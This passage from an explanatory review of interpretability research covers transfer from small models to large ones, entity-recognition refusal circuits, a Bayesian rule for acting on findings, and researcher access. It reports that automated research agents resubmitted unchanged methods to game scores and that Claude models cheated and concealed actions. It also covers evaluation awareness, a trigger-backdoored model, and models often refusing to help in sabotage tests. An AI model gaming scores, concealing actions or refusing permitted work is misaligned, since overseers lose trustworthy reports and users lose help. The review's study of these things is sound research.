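When a question about months requires adding 6 and 8, Llama gets 14 using the same circles it uses for ordinary sums, then converts 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. When they patched in the other direction, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. For month questions that Llama had got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the second patch produced the right sum in 63% of cases, so Llama had often added correctly and then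 failed to convert the sum to a month.

Most of the adding in layer 18, where Llama combines the two numbers, depends on 28 neurons. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that layer's MLP to zero cut it only to 86%. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, roughly 17 of the 28 read one number through one set of weights and the other number through a second set, and the MLP then multiplies the results. The clock identity needs products like these, so this multiplication may be part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. But in ordinary addition, all 28 neurons mix the two numbers in both sets of weights. Feucht and colleagues do not assume that any of this holds beyond Llama-3.1-8B.

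Models seem to need additional mechanisms for longer numbers. *Close enough?* cites work that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as a single token. It also cites work that attributes errors in ten-digit sums to noise, which pushes an internal carry signal over a digit boundary and leaves the answer off by one.

The larger models studied use periodic features to compute part of the answer as a remainder, as the toy model does. However, the frequencies are different, Llama does not use a circle matched to the task, and nobody has shown the complete algorithm at work in a production model.

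### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

The other case began in open language models rather than a toy model. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) investigated why models sometimes invent facts about unfamiliar people and things. They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong.

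They then searched the models' SAE features for ones that separated the two groups in all four categories. In the 2B model, one feature fires on names such as Michael Jordan and "Yellow Submarine", and another fires on names such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best separated the groups were in the middle layers.

To test whether these features affect behaviour, they steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names. They used ten random SAE features as a control. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every question in every category. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals.

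Ferrando and colleagues steered with a vector about twice the length of the activations, eight times the relative strength Anthropic later used on Claude Opus 4.5. But they applied it only at the end of the name and at the few tokens that close the question. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the near-total refusal in the smallest model was a poor guide even to models four times its size.

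The features did transfer from the base version of Gemma to the chat version. The SAEs came from the base version, which hadn't yet been trained to decline questions it can't answer, but the same directions affected refusals in the chat version. That training therefore probably used a recognition mechanism that already existed. Part of this mechanism works through attention. The heads that retrieve facts about a name attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to known names too.

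### Refusal by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues found a related circuit in Haiku. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it had no record of such a person. The circuit suggests that refusing is the default. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active whenever a user asks the assistant a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen that activity. If Haiku recognises the name, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answers the question.

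They tested this account by changing the features on individual prompts.

| Question | Normal response | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Strengthen "known" features | Names a seemingly random sport |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Weaken "known answer" features | Sometimes gives an uncertain reply, such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Strengthen "unfamiliar name" features | Does not refuse |
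| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" features | Invents an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper Karpathy didn't write | Weaken "known" features | Eventually refuses |

The finding in the last row may explain one kind of made-up answer. The name of Karpathy, an AI researcher, is familiar enough to Haiku to suppress the refusal, but Haiku can't correctly name any of his papers, so it guesses a famous paper from his field.

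Lindsey and colleagues write that they "corroborate" the findings of Ferrando and colleagues. They used a different tool on a different company's model and described a fuller circuit. But they already knew of the earlier work, so their result is less independent than the one on addition. They also did not make a prediction from the Gemma results in advance and then test it, which would have been stricter.

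A prediction about Haiku based on Gemma 2 2B would have been only partly right. In both models, features for recognising a name affect whether the model answers. But in Gemma, strengthening the unknown-name feature was the most effective intervention, and it made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. The equivalent change in Haiku did not alter its answer about Jordan. Strengthening the known-name features only slightly affected refusals in Gemma, but it made Haiku invent an answer.

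The Haiku results are also case studies, so there is no success rate over a large set of questions to compare with Gemma's near-total refusal. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried with the method, and they chose their examples from these successes. They also had to change the features by large amounts compared with their normal activity, which they think suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism.

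### From recognition to refusal

Three studies from 2026 suggest that recognising a name and deciding whether to answer are more separate than either account implies. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, deliberately extended the Gemma 2 finding to newer models, using Polish people and places. In Gemma-4-12B, adding or subtracting a familiarity direction at one layer raised refusals on well-known names from 24% to 100% and lowered them on unknown names from 73% to zero. This is the clearest planned confirmation so far, in a model two generations later in the same family.

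Brzezinka also trained probes on eleven other open models. Probes could distinguish real names from invented ones in all four model families, but only Gemma-4-12B refused questions unprompted. Qwen3-14B answered nearly everything, and was right only 16% of the time even about the most popular names. Detecting familiarity in a target model with a probe therefore gives no reason to expect that the model will decline questions about unfamiliar names.

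Whether a model invents an answer depends on the kind of question as well as the name. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about made-up people and things, using 15 kinds of question, such as which instrument someone plays. Some relations are nearly linear, so a single linear map can turn the model's representation of the subject into its representation of the answer. That map gives some output even for a subject the model has never seen. The more linear the relation, the more often the models invented an answer instead of refusing, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. The models knew none of the names, so recognition can't explain the difference.

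Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, describe almost the reverse of Haiku's default refusal. They studied ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that had no definite answer or lacked the necessary information. Components in earlier layers promote answering, and components in later layers counteract them, often too weakly. On average, the models favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Amplifying the components that promote answering almost eliminated mistaken refusals, but amplifying those that promote refusal, even a thousandfold, hardly reduced unsupported answers. Similarly, it was easier to make Haiku answer about Batkin than refuse about Jordan.

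The two accounts may not conflict, because a question with a missing fact is different from a question about a stranger. Haiku may also have had more training in declining to answer than the open models did. Running the questions about Batkin and Jordan through Nguyen and colleagues' ten models would show whether the difference comes from the models or the questions.

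## How much confirmation is enough before acting?

Most of the findings described so far held only partly in larger models, and the tests behind them had gaps. Whether that is enough depends on what someone wants to do next. A 60% chance that a finding holds in the target model may be plenty for choosing the next experiment, but far too low to justify releasing a model that could do serious harm.

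### The decision rule

Suppose that acting on a finding brings a gain *B* if it holds in the target and a loss *C* if it doesn't, compared with not acting. If *p* is the probability that it holds, acting is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average. This is positive when

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the loss is nine times the gain, it is 90%.

For illustration, suppose a researcher gives a finding a 50% chance of holding in the target, and has a test that passes 80% of true findings and 20% of false ones. If the finding passes, its probability rises to

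$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.2}=0.80$$

Every pass multiplies the odds by 4 (0.8/0.2), so a second, independent pass raises them from 4:1 to 16:1, a probability of 94%. A 90% threshold therefore requires two passes. A failure divides the odds by 4, so one pass and one failure return the probability to 50%.

The rule also shows when a test isn't worth running. If the gain is nine times the loss, the threshold for acting is 10%. Even after a failed test, the probability would be 20%, so the researcher would act either way.

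The two pass rates matter as much as the number of tests. Researchers can estimate the 20% pass rate for false findings by running the test on things that should fail it, such as random directions or directions from shuffled labels, and the 80% rate for real findings by running it on mechanisms deliberately built into a model.

*D07 — Cross-Scale Transfer*, a project page about testing circuits in GPT-2 models of three sizes, proposes fixed cut-offs instead. It maps the smaller model's circuit onto the larger one by role and relative depth. It calls the circuit independent of scale if the mapped components make up more than 70% of the larger model's circuit, and specific to one size if they make up less than 30%. These cut-offs are convenient for describing a result, but a 75% overlap could be enough for one decision and too little for another.

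### Tests that share a flaw

The second pass raised the probability to 94% only because the tests were independent, meaning that a false finding that had passed the first test was no more likely than any other false finding to pass the second. In practice, tests of the same finding often share weaknesses. If a probe meant to detect complaints measures length instead, it will pass on two different sets of reviews if the complaints are longer in both.

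Suppose one in ten false findings has a flaw like this and passes every time, while the rest pass each test 11% of the time. The overall pass rate for false findings is still 20%, but now about 11% of them pass both tests, instead of 4%. Two passes then give

$$\frac{0.64}{0.64+0.11}\approx 0.85$$

which is below the 90% threshold. A third pass on the same kind of test would lower the probability slightly, to 83%, because true findings sometimes fail a test and the flawed ones never do.

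*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a weakness in three common kinds of evidence that a model's explanation of its own decision draws on whatever actually drove the decision, such as a hint in the prompt. Researchers may show that a few components carry most of the effect, that patching activations from the decision into the explanation changes the explanation, or that a probe can detect the hint. All three results can partly reflect things unrelated to the hint, since some components matter for almost everything a model does. To test the first kind of evidence, the paper proposes comparing those few components with others of the same type, layer and general importance. If the others recover as much of the effect, the claim fails. Li and Subramani's experiments suggest that such failures are a real danger, since removing another task's circuit often did nearly as much harm as removing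 the right one.

### Checking descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6

The best protection against a shared flaw is a second method with different weaknesses. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of this approach in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. A natural language autoencoder learns to describe activations in words and to rebuild them from those descriptions, but its training doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

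The descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model was reading. The researchers found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across several tokens. So they treated the descriptions as a source of hypotheses and checked the important ones in other ways.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the descriptions had referred to Russian long before the answer began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the switch. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples that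 paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language.

Finding these examples in the training data strongly corroborates the description, because the data exist independently of the autoencoder. A made-up description would probably not have led anyone to those examples. Retraining the model without them would directly test whether they were the cause.

In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which traces how features contribute to an output, agreed with this account, showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. This check is less independent than the one on training data because both methods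 read the model's activations, though they process them differently.

The evidence on evaluation awareness is even less independent. The researchers predicted that the descriptions would mention testing more often in evaluations than in real use, more often when they steered the model towards "this is a test", and less often when they made the prompts more realistic. The results broadly matched these predictions, though several of the differences for the realistic prompts were within noise. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions referred to a test in more than 5% of transcripts, compared with 4% for real coding sessions. In seven of those ten evaluations, the model itself never mentioned a test.

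All three predictions could also hold if the autoencoder were detecting test-like wording, or the steering vector itself, rather than a belief that affects what the model does. Confirming all three should therefore raise confidence less than confirming three independent predictions would. The method also misses cases, as on a blackmail evaluation where the descriptions revealed awareness less often than the model's own statements did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare situations.

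### Two explanations for Claude Mythos Preview

Evidence can also accumulate without favouring either of two explanations. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) argues that this is true of the evidence in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The card uses emotion vectors, which are directions computed from stories about human emotions such as desperation. Activity along the desperation vector rose while the model kept failing at a task and fell once the model found a way to proceed, even by cheating.

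One explanation is that the model has functional emotions, internal states that work like emotions and drive its behaviour. The other is that the model represents its situation, such as having few options left or being observed, and emotion vectors pick up part of that representation only because people describe such situations in emotional language.

Both explanations predict that the desperation vector will be active when the model is stuck, and that steering with it can change behaviour. If a result is equally likely under both, it doesn't change the odds between them, and neither will more results of the same kind.

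Peiris proposes a test that could distinguish between them. For two episodes in which the model concealed something it had done, the card reports SAE features, including ones for concealment and strategic manipulation, but no emotion vectors. The test would run the emotion probes on those episodes. If the probes stay flat while the SAE features are active, emotion vectors miss something important. If the probes clearly follow the SAE features, the emotional explanation gains support. A second test would check whether features linked to cheating become active before desperation rises in the cheating episodes.

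Peiris prefers the explanation based on situations because the results on emotions seem to conflict. Vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions and vectors for negative emotions reduced them, yet desperation, a negative emotion, came before cheating. But "the situation changed" can be made to fit almost any sequence of events after the fact, and Peiris makes a similar complaint about explaining each behaviour with a new emotion. Flat probes during concealment would show that a monitor built on emotion vectors could miss it, which may be the more useful thing to know. They wouldn't show that emotions play no part elsewhere.

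### Why the proxy result needs a discount

The example assumed an initial 50% chance that the finding would hold in the target. In practice, researchers usually base this estimate on the proxy result, which is often the best of many attempts. Some of that result's success may be luck, and some may depend on features of the proxy that the target lacks.

Luck alone can make the top-scoring method look much better than it is. Suppose 150 methods each have a true score of 50% of a performance gap closed, and each measurement has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The highest measured score will typically be about 63%. If the researcher measures that method again on fresh data, its expected score is 50%.

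Searching through candidates weakens a pass-or-fail test in the same way. Suppose there is a 50% chance that exactly one of ten candidate directions is real and a 50% chance that none is. With the pass rates from the earlier example, at least one candidate will pass 97% of the time if a real one is among them and 89% of the time if none is. Learning that at least one passed therefore raises the probability that one is real from 50% to only 52%. Trying the candidates one at a time and stopping at the first success doesn't avoid the problem. *What Would Falsify It?* calls this a search and does not count the eventual success as evidence. Picking favourable examples has a similar effect, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists it among the weaknesses of existing work.

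*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar test on BERT, an older language model, with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

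The paper recommends running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network as well as the real one. This would catch findings that appear even without a learned mechanism, but it wouldn't catch a mechanism that exists in the small model and is absent from the large one.

### Methods found by automated researchers

A case from research on training methods, not interpretability, shows how much of a proxy result can disappear. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment where nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker model as its teacher. A method's score was the share of a performance gap it recovered, where 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher and 1 meant it did as well as it could have with correct labels.

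The experiment used small Qwen models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. After five more days, the automated researchers reached 0.97. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which they had used in the search. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse.

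When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. This doesn't prove the method had no effect, since the trial tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method. But Anthropic observed that the automated researchers tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and datasets they work with. It suggested letting them test their ideas on several domains and datasets during the search.

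*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from August 2026, reported better transfer. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery, in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each problem, a method had to improve several benchmarks without a significant loss of general ability. The leading methods also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. That fits Anthropic's earlier suggestion, but the two studies worked on different problems, so other differences may have contributed to the better transfer.

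Chen, Wen and Kirchner used the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then judged the chosen method with Petri, an automated audit that had played no part in the choice. They warn that the best score from about 150 methods is "biased upwards". Some agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. These resubmissions made up 26 of the 39 methods that the researchers flagged for cheating.

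The August results do not overturn the disappointing trial on Claude Sonnet 4, because the larger models in the transfer test had at most 14 billion parameters. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 searched for its method on Opus 4.8 itself, so this isn't evidence that a method found in a small model will work in a large one. The 65% is also the best result from more than 50 attempts, measured by the same kind of audit that guided the search.

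A researcher could get a better starting probability by checking how often similar proxy results have held in larger models. If three in ten had held, two independent passes would raise the probability to 87% instead of 94%, and the finding would no longer meet a 90% threshold.

### Measurable tasks or stricter tests?

Researchers disagree about what tests an interpretability finding should have to pass. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues for judging research by its results on "proxy tasks", measurable tasks that stand in for goals researchers can't yet measure, such as making future AI systems safe. Proxy tasks are different from proxy models.

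The team's main example is its own work on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 on them, partly on reducing their error in reconstructing activations, but it couldn't tell from that error what SAEs were useful for. It learned more by testing specific predictions. It expected probes built on SAE features to generalise better to unfamiliar data, which mostly turned out to be false. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. The team cut back its SAE research as a result, although it still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody was looking for. It also holds work on toy models and models like GPT-2 small to a higher standard, because those models' quirks may not generalise.

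The team acknowledges the danger that a task can stop being a good stand-in for the goal. It gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could do very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for such gaps, but has no general method for finding them. Under the decision rule, passing the task may raise the probability that a tool detects careless lies without raising the probability that it detects dangerous ones.

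*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a personal blog post from May 2026, objects that researchers can end up improving a metric instead of asking whether they have understood anything. Its example is natural language autoencoders, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a particular description. The language-switching case suggests that these autoencoders can still be useful if other evidence confirms their descriptions.

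*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the aim of understanding networks completely. Understanding would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for instance when a well-behaved model might be scheming. It could also reveal that a safety method is about to stop working. But the post concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest available tests, so anyone who required a pass before acting on a circuit could never act.

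Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), offer formal tests that existing circuits can sometimes pass:

- Equivalence: on random examples, the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
- Independence: with the circuit disabled, the rest of the model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant connection that the researchers have added at random.

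Two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand met these criteria, and four circuits discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. For example, the induction circuit passed two of the three tests, and two of the circuits could lose 20% of their connections with little effect. All four were still far from random collections of components. However, a circuit passes each test unless the data show a clear failure, so a pass on a small dataset is weak evidence.

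Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked instead whether competent analysts would agree. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk systems work, and a circuit could be part of that documentation. Mahale searched GPT-2 small for the circuit behind the name task, using 15,840 combinations of settings from published research. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed procedure turned each circuit into a statement about its size and position. Two of these statements chosen at random differed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) described a large circuit mainly in the early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) described a small one mainly in the late layers. Analysts using this circuit to predict where to look in a larger model could therefore get opposite predictions from the same small model.

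Under Mahale's most lenient rule, a statement is fit for filing only if 80% of the analyses agree on it. The study may overstate how much analyses disagree, because experts would not consider all the combinations equally good, and one of the four metrics produced just over half of the circuits. Disagreement fell to 27.1% when size was held fixed and left out of the statement. Analysts who agree could also all be making the same mistake.

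Lin and Liu want papers with causal claims to list their assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. This would make it easier to see when two tests depend on the same assumption. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third paper later found that each was partly right. *Auditable* proposes a shared platform for replications, criticism and negative results, which could also provide the success rates that the decision rule needs.

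### Four decisions

The table applies the rule to four decisions, using illustrative ratios of loss to gain. The last column assumes a 50% starting probability and independent tests with the pass rates from the first example.

| Decision | Loss divided by gain | Threshold | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to study next | 1/9 | 10% | 0 |
| Adding a monitor with a fallback | 1 | 50% | 1 |
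| Changing how a model is trained | 9 | 90% | 2 |
| Clearing a model for release | 99 | 99% | 4 |

Choosing what to study next usually risks only some time and computing power. Google DeepMind's team aims to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is promising. It based its decision to reduce SAE research on results from a few tasks. Unverified descriptions were enough for Anthropic to search the training data for the cause of the language switching. That search produced much better evidence, so acting early on a weak finding can be a low-effort way to test it.

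To use a monitor, developers need evidence that it detects what it should, whether or not anyone understands how. Google's evidence for its Gemini misuse probes included error rates on test sets, and the cascade design limits the harm from mistakes by sending uncertain cases to a language model. If a company removed other safeguards because it trusted the monitor, a missed attack would do more harm, so the company would need more confirmation first. A monitor based on emotion vectors could similarly be a useful addition under either explanation Peiris describes, but it would be risky as the only check for concealment.

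Changing a model's training can affect everything it does, and may hide a problem without removing it. How much confirmation is needed depends on the change. A suspicion may be enough to justify removing some training data, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.5, since leaving out a small amount is unlikely to do much harm. A new training method needs a trial in the large model itself. Such a trial showed Anthropic that its automated researchers' method didn't clearly help Claude Sonnet 4. Even the August study checked for side effects only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, and didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training.

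How much confirmation a finding needs before a release decision depends on whether it is a warning or a reassurance. Acting on a false warning may delay a safe model, while acting on a false reassurance may release a dangerous one, so even a moderate probability can justify acting on a warning. Anthropic has relied on behavioural tests for release decisions and used steering to check whether the model's recognition of the tests had distorted the results. The steering experiments are more convincing as a warning about Claude Sonnet 4.5's test scores than as reassurance about later models, because a small effect could mean that the steering vectors missed the relevant representations.

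Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, find that the evidence required rises steeply with the stakes. They want decision-makers to identify the simplifications behind a safety argument and explain why each is "true enough" for the decision. The assumption that a small model resembles the large one would be a natural simplification to include. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on two scenarios and found it workable, but haven't yet tested whether it can measure how well a decision-maker understands the argument. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), methods for building safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) are still at an early stage, and there is little guidance on how to include the results of risk analyses.

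The table's figure of four passes for a release decision is also optimistic, because it assumes the tests are independent. In the earlier example, where one in ten false findings had a flaw that every test missed, the probability that a finding is true never rises above about 85%, however many of those tests it passes. Reaching 99% would take a test that the flawed findings could fail.

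## Who can run the test in the target, and how is the work divided?

Anyone with enough hardware can run a test inside an open model. If the target is Claude, GPT or Gemini, only the company that owns it can freely read and change its activations. An outside researcher has to use a weaker test, study an open model instead, or persuade the company to run the experiment.

### Levels of access

Suppose researchers find a direction in a small model that represents "this user is a child". They predict that a larger model has such a direction too, and that it makes the model's explanations simpler. The table shows what each kind of access would let them test.

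| Access to the target | What the researchers could test |
|---|---|
| Text only | Whether explanations get simpler when a message mentions homework or a school trip |
| Output probabilities | Whether such a cue makes simple words slightly more likely, even if the reply stays the same |
| Reading activations | Whether a probe can tell young users from adults, and whether the proxy's probe works on translated activations |
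| Changing activations | Whether steering or patching the representation changes the explanation |
| Training checkpoints | Whether the representation forms before the explanations start to adapt |

The first three kinds of access can't show that the target uses the representation. For that, researchers have to change the activations.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the first four kinds of access, but may not get checkpoints, because the developer may publish only the final version. A company can also let outsiders talk to an unfinished version of its model without showing them any activations.

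### NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

Open weights are of little use to a researcher who can't run the model. Bau (2024) writes in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* that most academics can't run models with more than about 100 billion parameters.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University, keeps large open models loaded on shared computers so that researchers can experiment on them over the internet. They write their experiments with NNsight, a free package that extends PyTorch, a standard programming toolkit for neural networks. An experiment runs as follows:

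1. The researcher writes code that names a model, a prompt and the changes to make. NNsight doesn't run this code immediately. It records the operations as an intervention graph.
2. The graph connects to the model's own computation in two ways. A "getter" copies a value out of the model, such as the output of layer 40, and a "setter" puts a new value in.
3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF. Switching from a local run to a remote one takes a single setting in the code.
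4. NDIF runs the model with the researcher's operations inserted at the right points. If the model is too large for one machine, several share its weights, and each receives the whole graph.
5. NDIF returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

The graph can't contain loops, so a change to layer 10 can't depend on what layer 20 computes later in the same run. Otherwise, the researcher can do almost anything that PyTorch allows, including patching, steering, computing gradients and training. In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, three lines of code set three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to a high value while the model processes "The truth is the", and it outputs "lie" instead of "truth".

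Sharing a loaded model saves memory and time. If ten groups each loaded their own copy of a 405-billion-parameter model, they would need 8.1 terabytes of memory in total, and each would have to wait for its copy to load. Petals, an earlier service, spreads a model over volunteers' computers, but activations have to travel to the researcher and back for each custom intervention. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that NDIF was about as fast as Petals for ordinary use and much faster for interventions.

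The system suits work that starts in a small proxy model. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes developing a method on a small model locally and then running the same code on a large one. Researchers still have to choose the layer and steering strength for the target model.

NDIF runs on Delta, a computing cluster at the University of Illinois whose processors include Nvidia's H200 and A40. NSF, the US agency that funds NDIF, also mentions a second cluster, DeltaAI, in *NAIRR at 2 years*. Access to NDIF is free for researchers and educators with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, while NNsight is available worldwide. NDIF's *Get Started* lists Llama 3.1 models of several sizes and DeepSeek-R1 models. In *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, NDIF adds OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and offers to load other models on request, including training checkpoints, which would let researchers test when a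 mechanism forms.

This could help close the gap in size that the survey of 184 studies found, but it doesn't work for closed models. NDIF can only run a graph on a model whose weights it holds, and the companies behind Claude, GPT and Gemini keep theirs private. Those companies could run the same software on their own computers, but outsiders would need permission to use it.

### A method that began outside

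Laboratories use methods developed elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, borrowed contrasting prompts from Hua and colleagues for Claude Opus 4.5. A better-documented case is logit-difference amplification, which the interpretability company Goodfire introduced in 2025 in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. Goodfire developed the method to find behaviour that training has made slightly more common but that is still too rare to turn up in ordinary tests.

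The method compares a model with an earlier version of itself. At each token, it takes the logits from both versions and exaggerates the difference:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

It then picks the next token using the amplified logits, adds that token to the text, and repeats. Setting *α* to 0 gives the later model, and setting it to −1 gives the earlier one. A positive *α* goes further in the direction that training moved the model.

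Suppose a model is choosing between the words "task" and "test". The logit for "task" is 4 in both versions, while the logit for "test" has risen from 1 to 2, which raises its probability from 5% to 12%. Setting *α* to 1 raises the logit for "test" to 3 and its probability to 27%.

Goodfire tried this on small open models. It trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and asked the model an unrelated question about a marriage. Amplification raised the rate of harmful responses from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30. In another experiment, a model with a hidden trigger produced its forbidden phrase without the trigger in 1 in 5,000 responses, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50.

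Anthropic applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Claude Sonnet 4 and an earlier snapshot for comparison. On the honeypot scenarios, the amplified model's responses mentioned being tested more often than Sonnet 4.5's did, and often earlier. The amplified model also identified a test in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 hadn't. Anthropic took this as a sign that Sonnet 4.5 may represent being tested even when it is unlikely to mention it.

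That interpretation is plausible, but nobody uses the amplified model, and the formula exaggerates whatever training changed. Amplification also made the model blunter, and some of its replies to mistaken users began by offering "a reality check". Goodfire warns that the method can detect a behaviour but can't measure how common it is. Anthropic's result is therefore good evidence that training pushed the model towards mentioning tests, and weaker evidence of what the model recognises when it doesn't mention a test.

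Goodfire's method needs only the full logits from two versions of a model that share a vocabulary, not activations. But Anthropic's commercial service doesn't provide logits, so Goodfire couldn't have run the method on Claude without Anthropic's help.

### Eight days with a snapshot

In November 2025, Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 to test as it wished. Testing began on the 13th and lasted eight days. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute could read the full chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) for Anthropic's models but not for GPT-5.

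The institute wanted to know whether the model would sabotage safety research if it worked as an assistant inside an AI company. Its researchers studied the requests that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, sends to the model, and built a realistic imitation. Another model played the users and supplied the results of tool calls. The researchers found no sabotage by the snapshot or the three other models they tested, although the snapshot and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help.

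On ordinary coding tasks, even the best model distinguished the imitation from the institute's real Claude Code sessions only 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise. The snapshot's outputs mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of all scenarios without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. When asked directly, however, the snapshot was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at distinguishing tests from real use.

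All these measurements need only text. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements might miss a model that commits sabotage only when it is confident it won't be caught, and that evaluation awareness complicates their results. Steering could have helped with the second problem. Anthropic ran steering experiments on the same model, but on its own scenarios. Using steering to inhibit evaluation awareness in the institute's scenarios would have combined more realistic tests with the access that only Anthropic had.

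Another drawback of testing a snapshot is that the model may change before release. Anthropic reports that the model's remarks about being tested became more common later in training, until they were about as frequent as Sonnet 4.5's. Anyone who used the snapshot as a proxy for the released model would have expected far fewer such remarks. Anthropic saw no significant change in sabotage, so the snapshot's sabotage result probably still applied to the released model.

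This kind of access depends on the company's consent. In September 2026, Ticong reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. People who spoke to the *Financial Times* said this caused concern within the UK government.

### Introspection, from Claude to open models

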